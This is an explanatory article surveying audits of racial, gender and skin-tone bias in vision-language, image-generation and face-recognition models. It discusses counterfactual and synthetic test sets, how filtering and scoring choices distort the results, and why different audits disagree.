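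Howard and colleagues then had six models rank the pictures for neutral descriptions such as "a construction worker". For each group, they divided its share of the top results by its intended share and took the logarithm, then reported the highest value. With six races and two genders, each of the 12 groups should supply one of the top 12 pictures. If Latino men supplied four, their value would be log 4, or about 1.4. All six models favoured some groups, most strongly in the sets that varied race and gender.

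Editing a real photograph keeps more of the detail of everyday pictures than generating a whole scene does. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with 48 photographs of people in six occupations. It uses a Google image model to change only the face, making ten versions of each photograph, with a man and a woman from each of five racial groups. It then shows vision-language models two versions at a time and asks which person earns more, which is better educated, and which they would feel more comfortable approaching.

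The models usually picked men as the higher earners and women as safer to approach. They often judged that White men earned more than the person they were compared with, and that Black women earned less. In another test, Chen and colleagues gave the models a portrait and a short biography and asked for a suitable salary. Changing only the face could change the suggested salary, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models and occupations. The largest racial gaps were for chief executives.

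They also compared their results for one model with those from VisBias, a set of ordinary photographs with varying surroundings. The model's salary answers differed more between groups in the ordinary photographs, but its education answers for Black people differed more from the average in the edited ones. Surroundings can therefore hide a bias as well as exaggerate it.

*Cultural counterfactuals*, in which the technology company Thoughtworks describes its own collection, takes the opposite approach by keeping the person the same and changing the background. The company generated 7,200 pictures of people and used an editing model to insert the people into real photographs of places. The collection has 59,827 pictures in 10,331 sets. A set might show one woman in eight countries, in places of worship of six religions, or in homes at three levels of income. In tests of five vision-language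 models, the background affected the salaries and rents that the models recommended, but the pattern varied by model.

These sets isolate the effect of a person's surroundings, which makes them useful for traits such as nationality and religion that a face doesn't reveal. A developer could use them to check whether the photo-describing app treats a man differently when he stands outside a mosque. They don't isolate the effect of the person's appearance, so they can't show whether the app treats Moroccan and French people differently in the same street.

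### Why matched scenes can't give a national error rate

When only the person changes, the tester can measure the effect of appearance by averaging over scenes:

effect = average of (result with a person from group A − result with a person from group B)

Every scene appears once for each group, so a difficult scene counts equally for all of them. The formula doesn't use the groups' shares of the population, so the comparison is the same whether group B makes up 30% of a country or 1%.

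For the same reason, these sets can't show how often a model is wrong in a real country, where the groups don't appear in the same scenes. Consider again the invented country where the model is wrong about half of the people in scrubs and right about everyone else. Suppose a developer creates a counterfactual set in which 20% of the scenes show scrubs, with a version of each scene for every group:

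| Group | Share of population | Pictures with scrubs, in the country | Error rate in the country | Error rate in the counterfactual set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 8% | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| D | 2% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| **Country** | | | **7.3%** | **10%** |

The counterfactual set correctly shows that the model doesn't treat people differently because of their appearance. But reweighting its results gives 10% whatever the population shares are, so the 30% error rate for group D no longer shows up. To get the national figure right, the developer would need to know how often each group appears in each kind of scene, and the best source for that is a sample of real photographs.

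The researchers also chose their scenes to provoke bias. PAIRS includes a person in a ski mask and another opening a window, who might be a burglar or the owner of the house. Few photographs that blind users take would be so ambiguous. Chen and colleagues state that their results are not estimates for a population.

### Synthetic people in a forensic test

Generated people may also give different results from real ones. Geradts (2026) measured this difference for face recognition in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*. Geradts works at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, where experts compare faces from security cameras with those of suspects. Few collections show many real people from each ethnic group in security-camera footage, so Geradts generated 4,991 people, balanced across 18 ancestry groups, gender and age. Geradts made passport photographs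 and everyday scenes of each person, and also degraded the scenes to look like security-camera footage.

The eight face recognition systems performed almost equally well across groups on the passport photographs. On the simulated camera footage, South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean people had two to three times the average rate of false matches, while Europeans had almost none.

Courts need to know how strong a match is as evidence. Forensic experts can express this as a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the similarity score is if both pictures show the same person than if they show different people. Geradts found that using one formula to convert scores for everyone overstated the evidence for some groups and understated it for others. The table shows how many times larger the error was for the most overstated group than for the most understated one, converted from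 Geradts's logarithmic figures:

| Faces | Difference between the extreme groups |
|---|---|
| Synthetic people, simulated video | 5.6 times |
| Smaller synthetic set, first generator | 5.0 to 8.7 times |
| Same descriptions, second generator | 2.3 to 3.0 times |
| Real faces from BFW | 5.9 to 14.8 times |
| Real faces from RFW | 1.6 to 2.3 times |

(The ranges cover different face recognition systems.)

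Real and synthetic faces gave mostly the same results about which groups were worst affected. In both real collections, BFW and RFW, a single formula overstated the evidence against Indian people and understated it for white people, as it had with the synthetic faces. For Asian people, it overstated the evidence in BFW and slightly understated it in RFW. The size of the gap varied much more, and changing the generator alone roughly halved it.

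One reason is that generators make some groups look too alike. Geradts discarded anyone who closely resembled another synthetic person, which removed 70% of one generator's West African candidates but only 26% of its Northern European ones, so a developer would have to generate about 333 West Africans to keep 100, but only 135 Northern Europeans. Face recognition systems confuse similar faces more often, so part of the measured bias came from the generator. In a test of a vision-language model, near-identical people would make a result less precise, as repeated photographs of one person do.

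Geradts concludes that synthetic faces can show the direction of a bias but not its exact size, and recommends checking results against at least one set of real faces and a second generator. A developer who wants to use real people's ethnic data under the amended EU AI Act could cite this as evidence that synthetic data alone won't give an accurate error rate for each group.

### Traditional dress

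Generators can also give people the wrong clothes. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked two models for pictures of people from 206 countries cooking, jogging, playing soccer, drinking coffee and working on a laptop. Of the 2,060 pictures, 28.4% showed someone in traditional dress, which would sometimes be hard to run in. The share was especially high for the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa.

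One of the two models, OpenAI's DALL-E 3, rewrites prompts before generating a picture. Alsudais had not used the word "traditional", but it appeared in the rewritten prompts for 50.3% of the model's pictures with traditional dress and 16.6% of its other pictures. A developer who checked only the original prompts would not know about the added word. OpenAI's system also blocked some prompts that named Sudan, South Sudan or Myanmar, so a developer might be unable to fill a quota for people from those countries.

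In a test of the photo-describing app, such clothes would create a gap between groups that everyday photographs might not show. If the generated Nigerian accountants wore ceremonial robes and the Danish ones wore office clothes, the model might recognise fewer of the Nigerians' jobs. The developer could mistake the effect of the clothes for a response to the faces. Specifying the clothes in every prompt would help, if someone checked that the generator followed the instruction.

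### When one model checks another's pictures

Because people can't easily inspect hundreds of thousands of pictures, developers often have another model do it. Alsudais found that this can reinforce stereotypes. Three models that score how well a picture fits its description gave higher scores to pictures with traditional dress when the description named the country. The difference shrank or reversed when Alsudais removed the country's name. A developer who kept only the highest-scoring pictures of Nigerians would therefore tend to keep those in traditional dress.

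Using the tested model to filter the pictures is worse, because the filter can remove the pictures on which that model fails. Suppose a model gets the occupation wrong in 30% of group D's pictures, and the developer discards every picture where the model's answer doesn't match the prompt. The model's error rate on the remaining pictures is zero. The filter can also lower the error rate of a related model. If that model is also wrong on 30% of the original pictures, and two thirds of its mistakes are on pictures that the first model got wrong, its error rate falls to 14%.

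Several of the collections have this problem to some degree. Howard and colleagues used CLIP to filter their pictures, then tested CLIP and found it to be one of the two least skewed models. The filter may have contributed to that result, but they didn't measure how much. Thoughtworks used a large version of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL to discard pictures whose background it could not identify, and later tested a smaller version on identifying backgrounds. Geradts used one face recognition system to remove look-alikes and warns that the test results for that system are therefore too favourable.

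Automatic checks can also narrow the range of people shown in a group, as the filter for the LAION-400M labels did. Geradts had a vision-language model reject faces that didn't match the requested ancestry. This may have removed faces that look less typical of their group as well as the generator's mistakes.

Changing the tools is a partial remedy. Chen and colleagues repeated one of their tests with pictures from other editing models and found similar patterns, so the results are less likely to come from the quirks of one model. A developer could also filter the pictures with a model that won't be tested. But models trained on similar web pictures may share the same stereotypes, so people from the country in question should check a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected pictures. If the filter rejected many convincing pictures of one group, the developer can put them back.

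## Audits of vision-language models with photographs of real people

Auditors who test vision-language models with photographs of real people mostly reuse existing photo collections. Their audits therefore inherit each collection's mix of people and its group labels, which limits what the results can show about any one country.

### Questions about FHIBE's volunteers

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test two well-known older models, CLIP and BLIP-2. BLIP-2 can answer questions, so they asked it why the person in each picture was likeable, what the person's occupation was and what crime the person had committed. None of the questions mentioned gender or ancestry, and the question about crime could not be answered from the pictures.

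BLIP-2's answers about crime contained toxic words more often for people with African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use the pronoun "he". When asked about occupations, it sometimes gave harmless answers such as "teacher" and sometimes answered "drug dealer", "thief" or "prostitute". It also got pronouns wrong about five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he". Xiang and colleagues had tried several wordings of the questions and kept the ones that BLIP-2 answered most often. BLIP-2 might have left more questions unanswered with other wordings, so the test is better evidence of differences between groups than of how often users would see such answers.

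Xiang and colleagues had CLIP choose the description that best fitted each picture. It chose a gender-neutral one for 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she", which they interpret as treating men as the default. It also chose "rural" more often for people with African or Asian ancestry. That alone is weak evidence of bias, because those volunteers may have sent in more rural pictures. A second test, in which the researchers blacked out the person, is more convincing. CLIP got better at recognising indoor scenes and worse at recognising outdoor ones, especially in pictures of people with African ancestry, so the presence of a person had apparently made it more likely to choose "outdoor".

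Most volunteers in FHIBE live in the region of their ancestry. Far more of the pictures come from Africa than from Europe, so the results for African ancestry mostly cover people living in Africa. They are little help to a developer who wants to know how BLIP-2 would describe Black people in France.

### Equal groups and 100 personality traits

Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, built a test called GRAS from 5,010 pictures. For gender, race and age, they used 3,570 FairFace pictures, 510 from each of its seven race groups. For skin tone, they used 1,440 pictures of real faces from AI-Face, 144 for each of the ten Monk tones. They asked five small, openly available models whether each person had each of 100 traits, half good (such as "honest") and half bad (such as "cruel"), and recorded the probability of a "yes".

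The table shows the percentage of the 50 bad traits for which a group's average probability was higher than the overall average:

| Group | PaliGemma 2 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Phi-4 | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | 92% | 98% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Black | 26% | 98% | 46% | 66% | 84% |
| Latino | 84% | 0% | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| White | 58% | 2% | 4% | 26% | 98% |
| Indian | 36% | 2% | 22% | 4% | 0% |
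| Southeast Asian | 0% | 36% | 70% | 6% | 0% |
| East Asian | 0% | 18% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Skin tone 9 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Skin tone 10 (darkest) | 92% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 10% |

All five models linked Middle Eastern faces with bad traits, but their results differed for most other groups. Malik and colleagues conclude that the models attribute bad traits to darker skin, which is true of four models but not of BLIP-2 at the darkest tone. PaliGemma 2's results also seem inconsistent, with low figures for Black people and very high ones for the darkest skin tones. These figures come from two different collections of pictures, so differences in expression, age or picture quality could explain some of the inconsistency. Neither collection has labels for facial expression, and Malik and colleagues acknowledge that expressions may have influenced the answers.

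The composition of the set also affects which groups are above average. Suppose a model's average probability of calling someone "cruel" is 30% for White people, 50% for Black people and 20% for each of the other five groups. In a set with equal numbers from each group, the overall average is about 26%, so White people are above it. In a set that is 80% White and 20% Black, the same model's average is 34%, so White people are below it. A tester can avoid this problem by comparing groups directly with each other.

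GRAS also gives each model a bias score from 0 to 100. For each of four attributes (gender, race, age and skin tone), the researchers counted the traits with a statistically significant difference between groups in at least one of five wordings, then averaged the four counts. The models scored between 98 and 100, but the score doesn't measure the size of the differences. With 1,785 pictures of each gender, a gap of about 0.7 percentage points would be significant if the probabilities had a standard deviation of 10 points. Testing five wordings also makes false positives more likely. At the 5% significance level, an unbiased model would score between about 5 and 23, depending on how closely the results for the five wordings were related. Malik and colleagues, however, describe 0 as the unbiased ideal.

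The score depends on the number of pictures, so a developer couldn't compare it with the score from a national test set of a different size. A proportional set has few pictures of small groups, so it could produce a lower score only because it detects fewer differences.

There were five wordings because the same model can answer "Is the person in the image cruel?" and "Does the person look cruel?" differently for the same picture. Malik and colleagues found significant differences between wordings and recommend that auditors always use several.

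GRAS shows that these models respond differently to faces that annotators placed in different groups. It can't show how the models treat Black residents of the United States, for example, because the faces labelled Black come from many countries, and reweighting wouldn't change that.

### When the right answer is "cannot tell"

In GRAS, the models had to answer yes or no to questions that no photograph can settle. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) let models answer "cannot tell" to most such questions. They asked eight models 69 questions about each of 1,505 faces from UTKFace, covering job applications, law enforcement and health care. Thirty-eight of the questions were multiple choice. Some stated the relevant facts, for example that a candidate met every requirement, so the right answer followed from the question. Others asked whether someone was a doctor or a nurse, or a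 police officer or a suspect, and only "cannot tell" counted as a sound answer.

The table shows averages over the three subjects. An adverse answer is one that would harm the person, such as "suspect" or a refusal to invite a qualified candidate.

| Model | Sound answers | Guessed a role or status | Largest gap in guessing (points) | Largest gap in adverse answers (points) | Biased free-text answers |
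|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 5.4% | 7.1 | 0.4 | 12.2% |
| InternVL3 | 88.1% | 7.8% | 2.8 | 0.3 | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.7% | 13.1% | 11.7 | 2.0 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 6.9% | 4.4 | 0.2 | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8% | 31.9% | 8.1 | 1.2 | 11.2% |
| CogVLM | 62.3% | 30.6% | 2.7 | 2.1 | 21.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0% | 82.2% | 9.3 | 4.0 | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 21.9% | 99.0% | 0.7 | 6.2 | 14.6% |

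Llama 3.2 Vision guessed nearly every time, so how often it guessed differed least between groups. An auditor who looked only at that difference would rank it as the fairest model. Khazaie and colleagues therefore argue that a fair model has to both treat groups alike and refuse to judge people by their faces.

GPT-5.2 had the fewest biased free-text answers but gave sound answers to only 67.4% of the hiring questions, many of which offered just "yes" and "no". An answer that matched none of the options counted as wrong, so refusals may have lowered its score. Another model judged whether the free-text answers were biased. Some of those questions asked what mistaken concerns a security officer might have about the person, so the judging model could mark an answer as biased for describing the officer's prejudice.

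Khazaie and colleagues drew a 10% sample of the UTKFace pictures of people aged 25 to 65, so the ethnic mix follows that of the collection: 41% White, 23% Black, 18% Indian, 11% Asian and 6% "Other". The groups are neither equal in size nor proportional to any country's population. Some comparisons are fragile because the smaller groups have so few faces. On health care questions, InternVL3 gave adverse answers about Black people nine times as often as about Asian people (0.9% against 0.1%). But the 0.1% is a single answer out of 1,026, from six questions about each of 171 Asian faces. One more adverse answer about an Asian person would have cut the ratio to about 4.6. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

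UTKFace's labels are too broad to reweight the results to the population of Singapore or Brazil. The questions are easier to reuse, and Khazaie and colleagues suggest asking them about any image set with group labels. A developer could ask a model the same 69 questions about pictures of Brazilians who had stated their census category.

### Deciding what an unbiased result looks like

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) introduces VL-Gender, a set of 5,000 pictures with 1,000 from each of five sources. Two of the sources are tighter and looser crops of FairFace pictures. The set is balanced by gender and, where the source had the labels, by ethnicity. The researchers used a model to find pictures that revealed the person's job, and removed them. They then asked 22 openly available models about 20 personality traits, 21 skills and 40 occupations,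 using 648 variations of the wording for each topic. The answer options were "yes", "no" and "unsure".

All the models showed significant gender differences on more than 65% of the traits, and they tended to attribute bad traits to men. Among the skills that showed a strong gender difference, they associated most with women, but "lead" and "work under pressure" with men. Their answers about occupations resembled the gender split in the American labour market. They associated construction workers and carpenters with men and nurses and receptionists with women. In the United States, women make up 4.5% of construction workers, 3.1% of carpenters, 87% of registered nurses and 89.1% of receptionists.

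Balancing the pictures by ethnicity keeps one group from dominating the average, but the results cover only men and women overall, so they would hide a large difference in how a model treated Black women and White women. Although the comparison is with American workers, this isn't a test of Americans, because the pictures don't come from an American sample. A Brazilian developer could use the same questions, but would need pictures of Brazilians and Brazilian employment figures.

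Another audit, *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), uses equal shares as the standard. It used four versions of CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, to rank FairFace pictures for 33 health-care jobs and examined the top 100 for each job. On average, 68% of the faces for "surgeon" were male and 33% were Indian. For "nurse", only 1% to 10% were male, depending on the model.

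Siddiqui and colleagues counted a result as unbiased if it was half male and half female, with one seventh from each racial group and one third from each of three age bands. The measured bias depends heavily on this choice. If a model returns 5 men and 95 women for "nurse", the total variation distance from equal shares is 0.45, but the distance from the American nursing workforce, which is 13% male, is only 0.08. Equal shares are a sensible standard for gender and race here, because a ranking that ignored appearance would roughly reproduce the mix in FairFace. They make less sense for age, because one of the three bands is people under 20, so a third of the results in an unbiased search for surgeons would have to be children and teenagers.

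### Offensive labels in older models

Developers sometimes publish such tests themselves. When OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021, it reported a test on 10,000 FairFace pictures with labels that included "animal", "gorilla", "thief" and "criminal". CLIP misclassified about 14% of the pictures of Black people, compared with less than 8% for every other group. OpenAI named the collection, the number of pictures and the labels, so others could repeat the test with different faces. Readers of a system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) would need the same details, along with the number of people in each group and who assigned them to it, to judge how well its results apply to a particular country.

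In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues repeated OpenAI's test with the Chicago Face Database, which has standardised portraits of 597 people in the same grey T-shirt. The people photographed classified themselves as Black (197), White (183), Asian (109) or Latin (108). Birhane and colleagues added the label "human being" to OpenAI's list and tested 14 versions of OpenCLIP, some trained on 400 million captioned web pictures and others on 2 billion.

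The table shows how often two of the model designs labelled men "criminal". The last two rows average the four groups, first with equal weights and then weighted by their shares of the US population in the 2020 census (after leaving out the 5.5% of people in other groups).

| Men | Smaller model, 400 million pictures | Smaller model, 2 billion | Larger model, 400 million | Larger model, 2 billion |
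|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 89% | 49% | 12% | 77% |
| Latino | 84% | 38% | 2% | 71% |
| White | 63% | 27% | 8% | 61% |
| Asian | 42% | 10% | 0% | 29% |
| **Equal weights** | **69%** | **31%** | **6%** | **60%** |
| **US population weights** | **69%** | **31%** | **7%** | **63%** |

Reweighting is more reasonable here than in the other audits, since the people classified themselves in categories close to those of the US census. But it barely changes the overall rate, because White men get most of the weight in the American average and their rate is never far from the average of the four groups. Changing the model or its training data moves the overall rate by tens of points.

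The 63% is still not an estimate for American men, because the volunteers were not a random sample and people in ordinary photographs don't wear identical T-shirts. The results also depend on the list of labels, because "human being" was the only inoffensive option that fitted. Birhane and colleagues warn that replacing it with a synonym, or rewording the description, could easily reverse some of the results.

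*The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, 2025) reports a test of CLIP and BLIP-2 on more than 70,000 videos from Meta's two Casual Conversations collections. The models chose from the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a standard set of mostly objects and animals, plus "people" and "face". The researchers counted a result as harmful if most of the five best-fitting labels for a person were harmful ones, such as "pig" or "cockroach". This happened for 72.9% of people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with the lightest. For BLIP-2 alone, the figures were 44.5% and 6.7%.

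The high rates partly reflect the choice of labels. Since the researchers added only two ordinary words for people, at least three of the top five labels had to come from ImageNet. The label list can't explain the gap between skin tones, because it was the same for everyone, but lighting and surroundings could contribute. Hazirbas also found that masks, glasses and beards made harmful labels much less common. A tester could compare results across skin tones among the Brazilian or Indian volunteers in the second collection, but couldn't reweight them by ethnic group, because Meta didn't record ethnicity.

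### Matching faces to countries

*Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) tests which country models associate with a person, whereas the audits so far test how models evaluate a person. It gave four models FairFace photographs and recorded which description each model matched to them, from a list that included "A person from Japan" and "A person from Vietnam". BLIP-2 matched 67% of White faces to the United States and 80% of Black faces to the Democratic Republic of Congo.

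These figures depend on the lists. Madasu and colleagues drew up a separate one for each of six racial groups, usually with ten populous countries where the group is numerous:

| Group | Countries |
|---|---|
| White | United States, Russia, Brazil, Germany, France, Italy, United Kingdom, Spain, Ukraine, Argentina |
| Black | Nigeria, Ethiopia, Democratic Republic of Congo, United States, Brazil, South Africa, Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda, Ghana |
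| East Asian | China, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Vietnam, Thailand, Myanmar, South Korea, Malaysia, North Korea |

In the results tables, every country reported for a group comes from that group's own list. The models therefore apparently could not match a Black face to France, a White face to South Africa or an East Asian face to the United States. A test with these lists can't detect the assumption that French people are White, because the lists already contain that assumption.

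Nobody can mark the answers right or wrong either, because FairFace records the race annotators perceived, not the country where the person lives. A Black face could belong to someone from Kinshasa, Atlanta or Lyon, so the best answer is that the country can't be determined from the photo. A model that only produces similarity scores can't give that answer, because one country always scores highest.

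Even a very lopsided result doesn't prove that a model has a distorted picture of the world. Suppose a model can't distinguish Nigerians from Congolese people by their faces but knows how many people live in each country. Its best guess for every Black face would be Nigeria, which has the largest Black population on the list, and the test would record 100% for Nigeria. By the same reasoning, 67% for the United States is unsurprising, since it has more White people than any other country on the White list. The result for the Democratic Republic of Congo is harder to defend. The country has only about a seventh of the Black people in the ten listed countries, and Nigeria has about twice as many. (Both arguments ignore where FairFace's pictures actually come from.)

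Madasu and colleagues then added a trait to each description, such as "A criminal person from Ghana". BLIP-2 matched 86% of Black faces to the Democratic Republic of Congo when the trait was "criminal" and 91% when it was "hardworking". Every option contained the same trait, so the test can't show whether BLIP-2 classed the person as a criminal. BLIP-2 also chose that country most often when the descriptions had no trait. Madasu and colleagues write that BLIP-2 linked all the bad traits to the Democratic Republic of Congo, but their table lists Ethiopia for "lazy" and "dangerous". For South Asian faces, BLIP-2 chose Bhutan, which has fewer than a million people, for 11 of the 12 traits. This suggests a quirk in how the model handles country names more than a stereotype about South Asians.

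A better test would start with people whose country is known. The tester could show photographs of residents of a multi-ethnic country, offer the same list of countries for every picture, and count how often the model chose the right one. Take the invented country whose groups make up 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of the population, and suppose the model recognises them as residents at these rates:

| Group | Share of population | Matched to the right country | Share of all residents matched to another country |
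|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 28.0% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 10.0% |
| C | 8% | 20% | 6.4% |
| D | 2% | 5% | 1.9% |
| **Country** | | **53.7%** | **46.3%** |

The model's accuracy would be 60% on a test set that showed only group A, and about 34% on one with equal groups. On a set that matched the country's real makeup, it would be 53.7%, which is how often the model would place a randomly chosen resident correctly. The matched set also shows that most of the people the model mistakes for foreigners belong to the majority, although a member of group D is far more likely to be mistaken for one.

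The tester would also need pictures from other countries, because a model that answered "France" for every picture would get a perfect score on French residents of all ethnic groups.

### Recognising a country from a photograph

*Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models* (Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used pictures with known locations from Country211, a dataset OpenAI compiled from Flickr photographs with GPS coordinates. The dataset has 100 test pictures from each of 211 countries and territories. The pictures show buildings, landscapes, signs and food as well as people.

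Six models named the correct country 27.7% of the time on average when given no options. Accuracy was 49.1% for South Asia and 41.9% for North America, but only 11.8% for Central Africa and 11.1% for Central America. With five options, overall accuracy rose to 76.1% when the wrong options were random countries and 63.1% when they were neighbours or culturally similar countries. The language of the question changed overall accuracy by less than two percentage points.

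The models named the United States, India and Brazil too often. They frequently placed African pictures in India, which Kadiyala and colleagues consider evidence against a simple bias towards Western countries.

Every country has 100 pictures, so Bhutan counts as much as India in the overall score. Weighting by population would probably raise the score, because more than half of the world's people live in South, East and Southeast Asia, where accuracy was above 40%.

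Nothing controls who appears in a country's 100 pictures, which depend on who uploaded photographs to Flickr and could include tourists. Kadiyala and colleagues describe a picture from Afghanistan in which a flag reveals the country, but one person's ethnic appearance might lead a model to choose another country. A national test should measure such errors, but Country211 has no ethnic labels. If 30 of a country's pictures each showed one person, and those people matched the country's ethnic makeup, a minority that was 10% of the population would appear in three pictures. The study can be used to compare how well models recognise scenes from different countries, but not how well they recognise each country's people.

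### Why the audits disagree

BLIP-2 appears in several of these audits, sometimes with contradictory results. Xiang and colleagues (FHIBE) and Malik and colleagues (GRAS) tested the same version. In FHIBE, it gave toxic answers more often for people with Asian ancestry. In GRAS, its probabilities were above average on 98% of the bad traits for White faces, but on none of them for East Asian, Southeast Asian or Indian faces.

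The ethnic mix of the two sets can't explain much of this, because a model answers each question without seeing the other pictures. The labels may explain some of it, because FHIBE's Asian region includes Western Asia, and FairFace's annotators would call many people from there Middle Eastern, the group with the worst results in GRAS. The questions also differed, and a model that writes a toxic answer about a crime won't necessarily give a high probability to "cruel" or "greedy". To separate these explanations, someone would have to ask models the same questions about both sets of pictures.

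The audits differ on whether models treat women or men worse, most likely because their questions were worded differently. In the test that Hazirbas describes, one version of CLIP attached harmful labels to 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men. When Birhane and colleagues offered similar models the label "criminal", the models generally applied it more often to men. The labels in the first test were mostly animals and objects, while those in the second included three words for lawbreakers, so a model could easily be worse for women on one test and for men on the other. BLIP-2 was more consistent, giving more toxic, negative or harmful answers for men in FHIBE, GRAS and Casual Conversations.

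Other conflicts come from how the auditors scored the answers. A small version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 99 out of 100 for bias on GRAS, nearly the worst possible result. In *FairLens*, Khazaie and colleagues found an average gap of only two percentage points in adverse answers from a larger version. GRAS forced the model to answer yes or no and counted every statistically significant difference, however small. *FairLens* usually allowed "cannot tell" and measured the size of the gap.

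The way people appear in the pictures can also reverse a result. Xiang and colleagues found that programs that detect people in photographs did better on darker skin in FHIBE and on lighter skin in Meta's FACET collection. Accuracy depended strongly on how much of the body was visible. Among FHIBE pictures that showed most of the body, one of the programs showed no significant difference between skin tones. Matching both sets to the same census would not have resolved the conflict, because each group could still have been partly hidden more often in one set than in the other.

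The audits had mixed results on whether more advanced models are fairer. In VL-Gender, the newest and most capable models had the strongest gender bias about occupations. More training data made the larger OpenCLIP model more likely to call people criminals and the smaller ones less likely. In *FairLens*, GPT-5.2, the newest model in any of these audits, had the lowest rate of biased free-text answers. Developers have since released stronger models, so a company choosing one for its photo-describing app would have to run the tests again.
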